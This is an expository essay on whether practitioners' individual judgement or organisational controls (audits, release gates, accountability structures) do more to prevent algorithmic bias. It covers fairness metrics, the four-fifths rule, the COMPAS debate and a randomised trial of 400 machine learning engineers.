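# Individual judgement and organisational controls in preventing algorithmic bias

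## Algorithmic bias and the two ways of preventing it

Algorithmic bias is an unjustified or harmful systematic difference in how a software system treats different groups of people, or in how well it works for them. The term comes up mostly with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, and hospitals use them to decide which patients get extra care. A screening tool is biased if it turns away qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and a device is biased if it reads blood oxygen less accurately through dark skin.

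An organisation can try to keep bias out of its products by relying on individual judgement, where the practitioners who build and test a system notice a possible problem, weigh it and act on it, though no rule requires them to. It can also set up organisational controls, which are procedures, roles or rules that apply whoever does the work, such as an audit or a review board. Most organisations mix the two. The question is which does more to reduce harmful bias in the products people encounter.

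### Where bias enters a product

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two engineers that shows why "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. One engineer builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's because it had too few pictures of women. She adds more until the sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves on women. Her colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, built from people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it seldom picks women. He copies her remedy and collects many more records of women, but nothing changes. The ratings were a poor measure of real qualifications, so adding more of them reproduced the same fault.

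The colleague's trouble began with the choice of what to predict, as it did in a real case described in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021). Health systems wanted to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. No dataset has a column for "future health needs", so developers built models that predicted future health costs. Black patients who need care are less likely to get it, so their costs are lower, and a Black patient and a white patient with the same score could have very different needs. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues call this mismatch label choice bias. In their experience, it is far more common than bias from unrepresentative data. It is also harder to catch. The models predicted costs accurately for both groups, so a routine accuracy check would have found no problem.

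A more familiar problem is data that underrepresents some groups. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work in which a model trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising, for example, bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India. Careful sampling does not fully solve this, because a group that makes up 5% of a population will supply few examples even in a perfect sample. Accurate data can also give results that people object to. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that figure is a question about values that more data cannot settle.

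A model can also introduce bias when it applies the same rules to groups that differ in relevant ways. For instance, women and men with the same illness can show different symptoms, so a single model may work poorly for one sex. If the test data have the same gaps as the training data, the team will not see the problem before launch.

Many models produce a score, and someone then has to pick the decision threshold, the score above which a person gets the job interview or the loan. This choice can change how often one group passes relative to another, even if the model stays the same. Suppose men's scores form a bell curve, and women's scores form an identical curve that sits a quarter of a standard deviation lower. With the threshold at the men's average, 50% of men and about 40% of women pass, so the women's pass rate is 80% of the men's. If the threshold is raised until only 5% of men pass,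 2.9% of women pass, which is 58% of the men's rate.

Bias can also appear after release. A tool built on data from Boston may work poorly in Indianapolis, and a judge may read a risk score in a way its designers didn't plan for.

### How to measure it

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women:

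- selection rate for men: 200 / 1,000 = 20%
- selection rate for women: 140 / 1,000 = 14%
- impact ratio for women: 14% / 20% = 0.70

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Its usual benchmark, the four-fifths rule, comes from guidelines on hiring tests that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". The hiring tool's ratio is 0.70. It would rise to 0.80 if the tool passed 20 more women, or if it passed 25 fewer men and the same number of women. The second possibility is a good reason to look at the rates as well as the ratio.

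The guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) shows why sample size matters. One firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women; another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated bias against men. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one in the hiring tool example less than once in a thousand times. With 100 applicants of each sex and the same rates, it would do so about one time in four.

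Raghavan and Kim also stress that the four-fifths rule was always a rule of thumb for enforcement, and that US courts have generally declined to treat it as the legal test of discrimination. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional, because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The EEOC then announced plans to rescind them. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would leave liability for unequal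 effects in the statute, and employers could still calculate the impact ratio without the 0.8 threshold.

Selection rates don't show whether the tool chose the right people. An auditor needs error rates for that. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it passes. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 men are qualified, and 180 of the 200 men who pass are among them. The tool rejected 120 of 300 qualified men, a false negative rate of 40%, and passed 20 of 700 unqualified men, a false positive rate of about 3%. Now suppose 126 of the 140 women who pass are qualified. If the pool had 300 qualified women, the tool rejected 58% of them, a much higher rate than for qualified men. If it had only 210, the tool rejected 40%, the same rate as for qualified men. The impact ratio is 0.70 in both cases.

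Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so they can compute selection rates much more easily than false negative rates. Formulas that compare such outcomes or errors across groups are called fairness metrics, and they can conflict with one another.

### Individual judgement

An organisation that relies on its practitioners to prevent bias hopes they have what psychologists and ethicists call ethical sensitivity. In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) reviewed 108 studies of ethical sensitivity in nursing, accounting, teaching and other professions, and condensed their many definitions into three activities. Recognition is noticing, during a technical task, that the task raises an ethical issue. Particularisation is working out how large the problem is, whom it affects, what the options are and whose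 job it is. Judgement is deciding what to do, which may be nothing.

Both engineers in Suresh and Guttag's story recognised a problem, but only one diagnosed it correctly. The woman with the smile detector identified the cause, so her remedy worked. Her colleague was just as alert and willing to act, but he assumed that he had too little data when he actually had the wrong label. A conscientious person can misdiagnose a problem in this way without ever finding out.

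Researchers disagree about how much the term "ethical sensitivity" should cover. *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024) gives the narrower and more common definition, which is the ability to recognise ethical issues and attach importance to them, as a first stage before any decision. A wider definition is more useful for preventing bias, because an engineer who notices a disparity must also diagnose it correctly to prevent it.

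Most of the older research also has a weakness that matters for machine learning. Researchers typically gave people a written scenario and counted the ethical issues they named, and only 40 of Boyd's 108 studies measured judgement. Naming issues in a scenario written to contain them is much easier than noticing one in a spreadsheet while busy. Boyd also found that the literature treats sensitivity almost exclusively as a fixed property of individuals, though it might equally be a skill that people learn or a feature of teams. Training and well-placed prompts might help if people can learn sensitivity, whereas an organisation can only hire for it if it is fixed.

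### Organisational controls

Organisational controls differ in what they require and in who has to carry them out.

| Control | What happens | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The team works through set questions at set points in a project | The practitioners who build the system |
| Documentation | The makers of a dataset or model write down its origin, contents and suitable uses | Its makers write it; other practitioners, managers and auditors read it |
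| Internal audit | Staff measure how results differ between groups | A team inside the organisation, preferably separate from the builders |
| Outside audit | A third party makes a similar measurement | A hired firm, a regulator or independent researchers |
| Review board | A committee examines a system and advises on it or decides its fate | Staff from several departments, sometimes with members of affected groups |
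| Release gate | A product cannot launch until it meets a stated condition | Whoever has authority over the launch |
| Named owner | One person answers for the result | Usually a senior manager or executive |

A bias audit, internal or external, measures how a system's results differ between groups. The best-known form of documentation is the datasheet, a structured document that describes how a dataset was made, what it contains and what uses it suits. Boyd studied datasheets because practitioners often work with data collected by others and know little about where it came from.

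Obermeyer and colleagues combine several of these controls into one programme for health-care organisations. Staff first list every algorithm in use, which can be hard because some people do not realise that the risk score on their screen comes from one. An executive-level steward maintains the list and is accountable for it, working with a diverse committee that includes clinicians, data scientists and people from the groups that the audits will examine. The organisation then compares what each algorithm predicts with what it should predict, retrains those that fail, suspends those it cannot fix, and repeats the audits over time.

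The power to suspend separates this programme from a checklist on its own. Checklists, datasheets and audits produce information, while a release gate, or an owner with authority over the product, can stop a launch. An accountability structure makes a named person or body answerable for a result and able to act on it. Without one, nobody may have to respond to an audit's findings.

Judgement and controls are less separate than the table suggests, because people carry out every control. A practitioner fills in the checklist, carefully or not, and an auditor decides which groups to compare and which metric to use. Obermeyer and colleagues say plainly that automated checks are limited, because label choice bias comes to light only when a person states what the algorithm should be predicting and holds it to that. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161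 empirical studies, likewise locates responsible AI work in practitioners' everyday decisions and trade-offs. Controls also support judgement, as when a datasheet works, if it does, by helping an individual notice something.

Neither people nor procedures can operate alone, so a fair comparison must measure what a control adds to what the same people would have done without it. It must also measure how much of that benefit remains when they are hurried, inexperienced or indifferent.

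### The ladder of outcomes

Studies of both approaches measure very different things and often describe them all as success. It helps to sort their results by how far they get along a sequence of four outcomes:

1. Someone notices the possible bias.
2. Someone acts on it, for instance by raising it with a manager or collecting new data.
3. The model changes, or the threshold or the rules for its use do.
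4. The disparity in the deployed product falls.

The people a product affects benefit only if the disparity falls, and each earlier outcome can occur without the next. The engineer with the hiring model noticed the gap and acted on it, but his model behaved as before. The smile detector is the more successful example, but it shows only that the model changed. Its maker saw better results on her own data, and the people who later use the detector may not resemble the people in her pictures.

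Most of the evidence concerns whether people notice bias, an early step in preventing it, because noticing is easier to study than the later steps. A researcher can observe it in an hour, as Boyd did in an experiment with datasheets, whereas measuring a deployed product requires access that companies seldom give. An audit that finds an impact ratio of 0.70 also only detects a problem and does not correct it.

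Evidence from the top of the ladder has a different weakness. A before-and-after measurement can show that a disparity fell, but not what caused the fall. If the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.85 between one year and the next, an audit may have prompted a repair, an engineer may have fixed the model unasked, or a recruitment drive may have brought in a different pool of applicants. To separate the effect of a control from the effect of the people around it, researchers need to compare similar teams or products with and without the control.

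## Arguments for relying on people and for relying on controls

Few such comparisons exist, and the debate is older than any of them. It draws mostly on moral philosophy, psychology and the sociology of organisations, and several writers who make the best arguments for one side also accept much of the other side's case.

### Many hands

The oldest argument for controls is that in a large organisation it can be hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, different groups of engineers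 write different parts, and those parts depend on programs and hardware that other people made.

Machine learning involves more people, as *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes. One group decides what to predict and gathers the data, and another picks a type of model. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and others monitor it after release. Many teams also start from a model that a large company trained for general use. These teams had no part in making that model, and the company cannot foresee every way it will be used. Bias can enter through the dataset and grow when developers choose between versions.

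Conscientious people can miss a flaw in a model because each has a decent reason to think it is someone else's responsibility. In the case of the hiring model that seldom picked women, a manager asked for a suitability score, interviewers had rated the earlier candidates, an engineer trained a model on the ratings, and perhaps a recruiter set the threshold. All of them may have done their own jobs well, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the ratings measured suitability. A control can assign that check to a particular person.

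Thompson himself, however, defended personal responsibility. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse works for one person, it works for each possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. An engineer who ships a model she knows to be biased can't defend herself by saying that a colleague would have shipped it anyway.

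This reply deals well with blame but does less for prevention. Thompson accepts that an organisation can cause more harm than the total blame its members fairly deserve. He proposes appointing overseers to monitor how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes before something goes wrong, which is close to an accountability structure. He admits that this involves still more people, though with better-defined duties. He also sees a tension between the overseers' need for independence and their need for inside knowledge, which comes largely from years in the organisation and friendships with colleagues. A review board may not know which column of a dataset is unreliable if its members are outsiders, or may not want to say so if they are insiders.

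### Blind spots

People can also miss bias because of limits they don't see in themselves. Ordinary mental habits and pressures lead people to act against their own standards without realising it, which psychologists call bounded ethicality. *AI virtues* (Hagendorff, 2020) collects the research on this and applies it to AI practitioners. Asked to rate their own ethics against other people's on a scale from 0 to 100, most people give themselves more than 50. People predict that they will behave better than they do, and they judge harm to outsiders less severely than harm to people like themselves. Hurry, tiredness and money lead people to neglect ethical concerns, and under commercial pressure they can start to see an ethical decision as just a business decision.

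So an engineer's confidence that she would speak up about a disparity is weak evidence that she will. A rule requiring every team to measure and report disparities doesn't depend on her predicting her own behaviour correctly.

The people who design and run controls are prone to the same blind spots. Hagendorff notes that people overrate the ethics of their own organisation as well as their own, which is a reason to be wary of relying on an internal audit team. The argument therefore gives more support to measurement, since an impact ratio doesn't depend on the auditor's view of her own ethics, and to bringing in outsiders. It gives little support to a checklist that the same hurried person fills in. Most of the experiments also come from general psychology and not from machine-learning teams, so they make it likely that practitioners have blind spots but don't show how much bias those blind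 spots hide.

### Departures and deadlines

If the only person who knows that the interviewers' ratings are unreliable takes another job, the organisation loses her judgement, but it would keep a datasheet or a test that runs before every release. This continuity matters more in machine learning than in, say, surgery, because the effects of a design choice can take a long time to appear. Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that developers may never become aware of them.

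Controls also become less effective over time, however. Thompson observes that by the time an organisation's structure proves faulty, some of the people who designed it have usually left. Staff who inherit a checklist without knowing the reasons for its questions can easily fill it in by rote. A datasheet contains only what its writer thought worth recording, which may not include a fact that later matters.

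Incentives are a stronger argument for controls, in part because they affect even people who have noticed the problem and know what to do about it. Someone who asks to delay a launch bears the consequences, while strangers benefit. Mittelstadt describes developers under constant pressure to cut costs and increase profit, and warns that those who put the public's interests before the company's often suffer serious personal consequences. He finds it unacceptable for the people a system affects to have to rely on its developers' convictions.

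Hagendorff, who has more faith in those convictions, gives examples of the courage they require, such as insisting on a pilot when managers want to release a risky product as fast as possible, or on time to study the training data when the schedule is extremely tight. These are ordinary precautions, and an organisation that relies on its employees' courage to take them will often skip them. A release gate builds time for these precautions into the schedule, so nobody has to ask for it.

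But a manager who can waive the gate faces the same deadline, and will be most tempted to waive it for the launches that matter most. Penalties can also backfire. Hagendorff warns that a fine may increase the behaviour it targets, because people begin to treat it as a price. Staff may also concentrate on whatever the scheme covers and neglect the rest, or resist the rules simply because they are restrictive. His conclusion that simple schemes of reward and punishment are very likely to fail seems too strong. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study pooling earlier results) which found that a code of ethics has an effect when the organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it, but no discernible effect merely by existing. Enforcement may well be necessary, then, even if a fine alone achieves little.

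### Principles need someone to apply them

A control needs specific requirements, which are hard to write. Mittelstadt reports that by 2019 at least 84 public-private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, but a developer can't implement a principle such as fairness without instructions for a particular product. Getting from the principle to those instructions takes several steps. Each step needs its own justification, because people who agree on the principle may disagree about how to apply it.

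Somebody has to choose between sensible ways of turning a principle such as "treat applicants fairly" into a specific rule. The principle might become "do not disadvantage qualified women", and then "reject qualified women no more often than qualified men". The hiring tool that passed 20% of men and 14% of women meets this rule if the pool contains 210 qualified women. The principle might instead become "select men and women at similar rates", and then "keep the impact ratio at 0.8 or above". The tool fails this rule because its ratio is 0.70.

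Mittelstadt wants institutions to help practitioners apply vague principles, rather than leaving each to choose alone. Medicine's principles are just as vague, but ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies judge difficult cases and build up precedents, so doctors rarely need to reason from the principles directly. For AI, he wants a similar system that includes independent audits and perhaps licences for developers of high-risk systems. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes one part of this, an internal audit that takes a company's declared principles as objectives and checks, before release, for ways the product could fail to meet them. This gives the principles some effect, but the auditors must still decide what counts as a failure.

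### Character

Hagendorff thinks AI ethics should put less weight on principles and more on character. He names four virtues that practitioners need (justice, honesty, responsibility and care) and adds two that protect the others. Prudence is awareness of one's own biases, and fortitude is the will to act on one's ideals despite pressure from bosses, peers and deadlines. On this view, a just engineer will work against discrimination whether or not a rule requires it.

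One argument for relying on people's character is that it can handle cases no rule foresaw. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) retells an incident from content moderation at Facebook. A moderator saw a photograph of a Black child with white relatives. The caption, "a home is not a home without a pet", likened the child to an animal. Facebook's policies prohibited dehumanising speech, but she could not persuade her manager to take the post down, apparently because no rule covered an insult made by a picture and caption together. She would have removed it if she had been free to use her common sense. A bias checklist can have the same kind of gap, for example if it covers race and sex but the product fails on regional accents.

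The virtue-based approach has little evidence to support it. Hagendorff derived his four virtues by sorting the principles in published guidelines and asking which traits would lead people to satisfy them. This is a conceptual argument, so it can't establish whether teams with those traits release less biased products. He also cites research in which ethics professors behaved no more ethically than other people. He takes this to show that knowledge is not enough, but it is also a reason to expect less from ethics training. Good motives are also not enough to diagnose bias, as the hiring model case showed.

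Hagendorff wants organisations to work on both individual dispositions and organisational structures. His earlier *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) combines virtue ethics with a call for legal rules and independent audits.

### Policies that become ritual

Sociologists worry that organisations adopt controls for show. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations take on the procedures their society considers proper, whether or not these help with the work, because doing so brings legitimacy and resources and helps them survive. To protect that legitimacy, they let daily activity diverge from formal policy, which is called decoupling. A company might have a fairness board that meets every month while its product teams launch without consulting it. This can happen without anyone lying, and the board's members may be sincere.

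Vague laws also make it easier for employers to drift into symbolic compliance, in which a visible structure, such as an equal opportunity office, is taken as a sign that the employer obeys the law, whether or not it changes who gets hired. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises a 1992 article on American civil rights law by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance.

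Narayanan thinks that bias audits have become a ritual. Vendors of hiring software use them as a selling point but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors test whether the software can predict job performance. He has reason to doubt that it can. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses applicants from video, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the face. A tool that scored people at random would be useless for hiring, but it would select men and women at about the same rate and so easily pass an audit based on the impact ratio.

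Practitioners who complain about box-ticking are describing decoupling as they experience it at work. An employer that ignores an audit law altogether, as some in New York City may have done, has not adopted even the formal control. Still, the argument applies mainly to controls that lack power. An advisory board is easy to decouple from the work, but a release gate is part of the work, and a team has to deal with it somehow before launching. Even an empty policy gives outsiders something to hold the company to. Narayanan himself credits public scrutiny and legal action with several fixes, including changes to Facebook's ad targeting, and calls this a notable achievement.

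### Choosing a fairness metric

Better-designed controls might settle some of these disputes. They can't settle which fairness metric to use, and the reason is mathematical.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it found, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of the people who received it went on to reoffend. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings fit together with an identity that holds for any group:

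FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

A "positive" here is a high-risk label, and the symbols mean:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk

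The identity follows from counting. For example, a tool could have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with a base rate of 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label (20% of all such labels) | 100 | 40 |
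| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B, although the label is equally reliable in both groups and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. The gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce some gap in error rates.

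Developers can close the gap only by creating another. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8 would raise its false negative rate to 80%, and the tool would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. With the real data, Chouldechova estimated that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise to about 70%. Alternatively, a tool could have error rates of 20% in both groups, but then only half of the high-risk labels in group B would be correct, compared with 80% in group A. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool never makes a mistake, but an organisation cannot count on either.

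No tool can therefore satisfy a rule that requires equality on every metric. A tool can satisfy a rule that names one metric, but whoever writes that rule has to make a moral choice that can't be derived from the formula. The right choice depends largely on what the label does to people. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in group B (12 × 0.15), which is a strong reason to care about false positives. If the label leads to counselling, a false positive does little harm, and the main concern is the people the tool misses.

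The base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova warns that her data record only the reoffending that was detected. In the FBI statistics she cites, police forces cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the error affects every metric that uses those records.

### Could one choice serve every team?

An organisation still has good reasons to impose one metric on every team. A team that chooses its own can calculate several and report the one its model passes. Narayanan adds that when nobody else specifies the goals, the technologists who build the model choose them, and may go by whatever is technically convenient. In the public sector, he says, they have no proper authority to make that choice.

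Against this, Narayanan cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people can't usefully rank their values in the abstract. They find out how much of one value they would give up for another when they face a particular decision. For example, a company might sell both a hiring tool and a tool for offering patients extra care. Similar selection rates across groups are a reasonable aim for the hiring tool but could be harmful for the care tool, since a group with more illness ought to be selected more often. Narayanan sees metrics as diagnostics that people can use to detect discrimination, and thinks nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy.

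That goes too far for a company with twenty similar hiring products. Its teams would gain little by reopening the question for each one, and a fixed threshold would protect them from talking themselves into a convenient answer. An organisation can probably settle the metric for one kind of product in one kind of use, and revisit it when the use changes, but it can't sensibly settle one for everything it makes. It can still require all its teams to follow the same procedure, in which a named person chooses the metric before seeing the results, writes down why, and reports the other metrics too. This ensures that somebody makes the choice and can be questioned about it, though the choice still takes judgement.

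### A chain of probabilities

How much people or controls can add also depends on where an organisation is failing now. A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that someone must notice a bias, someone must raise it with a person who has authority, and that person must act:

chance of a fix = chance of noticing × chance of raising it once noticed × chance of action once raised

With chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the product is 0.09, so the organisation fixes 9 biases in every 100. The table shows the effect of improving only one link.

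| Link improved | Chance of a fix if the link gains 0.3 | Chance of a fix if the link becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing (0.6) | 0.135 | 0.15 |
| Raising (0.5) | 0.144 | 0.18 |
| Acting (0.3) | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Training that made practitioners notice every bias would still leave 85 in 100 unfixed. A release gate that raised the chance of action from 0.3 to 0.6 would fix more. Another organisation might have managers who respond to nearly everything they hear but practitioners who seldom spot a problem, with chances of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. It would fix about 14 in 100 biases. Managers who always acted would raise that only to 16, while adding 0.3 to the chance of noticing would raise it to 36.

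Whether individual judgement or organisational controls do more to prevent bias depends on which step is weakest: noticing a problem, raising it, or getting a manager to act. Both can help with the first two steps. Training and bias audits help people notice problems, and courage and a confidential reporting channel help people raise them. Individual judgement helps least with the last step, because a practitioner usually can't make a manager act.

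The model is misleading if taken too literally, because it lets each link change while the others stay fixed. In a real organisation they would change together. People who see their reports ignored stop making them, and may stop looking for problems. If a release gate doubled the chance of action to 0.6 and also encouraged practitioners to speak up, raising the chance that they report a problem from 0.5 to 0.7, the organisation would fix 25 biases in 100 instead of 18. If practitioners instead relied on the gate's reviewers to notice problems, and the overall chance of noticing fell to 0.4, it would fix only 12.

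A single chain also leaves out the possibility that several people could notice the same bias. If three people each had an independent 0.6 chance of noticing, together they would catch 94% of biases. Their chances may not be independent, however, because of the problem of many hands: each person may assume that one of the others is looking. Some biases are found or fixed outside the chain, as when an engineer quietly repairs her own model or a journalist finds the problem after launch.

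Attempted repairs can also fail, and if only half work, the original 0.09 becomes 0.045. The model counts every bias equally, so a company could double its score by fixing trivial disparities while missing the one that kept thousands of patients from getting extra care.

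## A randomised trial with 400 machine learning engineers

The probabilities in that model are invented, and few controlled experiments could supply real ones. In a particularly useful experiment in 2019, researchers randomly assigned about 400 engineers to different conditions and had each build a predictive model. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) uses the experiment to compare two common explanations of algorithmic bias. The first is that models trained on biased data tend to repeat the bias. The second is that programmers, most of whom are men, may write their own prejudices into the code, knowingly or not. An organisation that believes the first explanation should spend its money on better data, while one that believes the second should change which programmers it hires or how it trains them.

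### The engineers and their task

About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university and built their models as graded homework. These students averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and half had eight months or less, though 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The rest were 60 freelancers whom the researchers hired through an online platform, and who averaged 3.9 years' experience. Cowgill and colleagues say the freelancers made up 20% of the total, but the share is closer to 15%. Of all the engineers, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% were white and only about 5% were Black or Latino.

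The engineers all had to write a program that predicts a person's maths test score from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The data came from the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, an OECD survey that tests adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. Its first cycle covered people aged 16 to 65 in 37 countries, according to NVL's *Design of PIAAC survey of adult skills and its implications to data analysis* (2024). Each engineer then applied their program to 20,000 people who were not in the training data.

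All 20,000 people had taken a standardised test, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a true score. Employers lack this check because they have no results for the applicants they reject, and their reviews of the people they hire may be biased.

The programs made 8.2 million predictions in total, but each program's predictions share its faults, so there is less evidence than that figure suggests. For comparing working conditions, the sample is the 400 engineers, about 100 in each of four groups.

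### Four sets of working conditions

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Biased | The same reminder, plus a short paper on correcting the data |

The biased data had a sample selection problem: the people in it differed systematically from the population. The trial's public registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes the data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths.

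Such data can bias a model's predictions. Suppose women and men both average 260 points, with half of all women scoring 300 and half scoring 220. Now suppose a sample includes all the low-scoring women but only one in five of the high-scoring ones. It has 10 women who scored 300 for every 50 who scored 220, so the women in it average 233. A model that fits this sample well will predict women's scores 27 points too low on average. Adding more women to the data fixed the smile detector, but it would not help here if the new women came from the same source, because they would also average 233.

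The guidance paper explained, without jargon, some ways to correct this sort of problem. One is to give more weight to the kinds of people the sample lacks. In the example, counting each high-scoring woman five times brings the women's average back to 260. The method is difficult to use because an engineer has to know or estimate how many people of each kind are missing.

Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards at random. Students had to reach an accuracy threshold to pass the assignment, which was set higher for some than for others. Those who passed could earn extra credit, and some earned more than others for the same improvement. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses based on accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy on a representative set of people, so an engineer who didn't correct the selection problem stood to lose marks or money.

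To check directly for discrimination, the researchers gave the programs pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. Experiments on human recruiters often change the first name on a CV, but a name can also hint at a person's age or class, a problem that changing the recorded gender avoids. The test can still miss indirect bias, because a program that ignores gender will score both candidates the same but may underrate women because of, say, their occupation. Comparing predictions with true scores can reveal that kind of error.

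### Data and effort

Biased training data caused most of the bias, and engineers who received representative data produced less biased predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort. The published summary gives most of its other results without figures, so it doesn't establish how many points women gained.

Engineers with better data spent more hours on their programs, and the randomised rewards affected them more strongly. Cowgill and colleagues attribute this to an extra hour of work achieving more when the data are good. That makes sense, because an engineer who spends longer fitting a model to a biased sample may just get better at reproducing the sample's mistakes. If an hour of work removed three points of error with good data and one point with biased data, a bonus that bought ten extra hours would remove 30 points with good data and only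 10 with biased data. A company that rewards staff for fair models but leaves them with poor data is therefore paying for less productive hours.

The estimate of one third is less certain than the main finding. The researchers could randomise data and rewards but not effort, so dividing up the benefit requires assumptions about what the extra hours achieved.

Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, reports a talk in which Cowgill attributed more of the bias to data than to programmers, but said that programmers contribute too because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. This role differs from the one in the "biased programmers" theory because it concerns how hard programmers work, which an employer can influence without changing anyone's beliefs.

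### The engineers' backgrounds

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test infers a person's unconscious associations from how quickly they sort words, in this case words about gender and careers.

This finding counts against trying to prevent bias by hiring people from the affected groups and trusting them to notice it. The evidence is weaker for Black and Latino engineers than for women, however. The trial had roughly 115 women and 285 men, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in how biased their programs were. It had only about 20 Black or Latino engineers, and could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation between them and everyone else.

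The trial also didn't measure ethical sensitivity. Someone's speed at sorting words is weak evidence of whether they will notice that a dataset lacks high-scoring women, work out why and correct it. Engineers may differ greatly in that ability even if it has nothing to do with their sex or ethnicity. The results are evidence against using demographic traits as a proxy for good judgement, but they don't show how much good judgement helps to prevent bias.

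### Reminders and technical guidance

The reminder made programs more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. In this context bias is a consistent error in one direction, and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their average. The two add up to a standard measure of inaccuracy:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a program predicts women's scores 10 points too low on average, and its errors have a variance of 100. Its mean squared error is 10² + 100 = 200. If a reminder leads the engineer to work more carefully and the variance falls to 50, the mean squared error falls to 150. A manager who looks only at accuracy will see a 25% improvement. But the bias is still 10 points, so a woman whose true score is 275 gets a prediction of 265 on average and will usually miss an interview cut-off of 270.

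A plausible explanation is that people become more careful after a general warning but don't learn from it what is wrong with their data. In the chain of probabilities, the warning may have raised the chance that the engineers noticed a possible fault, but they still had to diagnose it.

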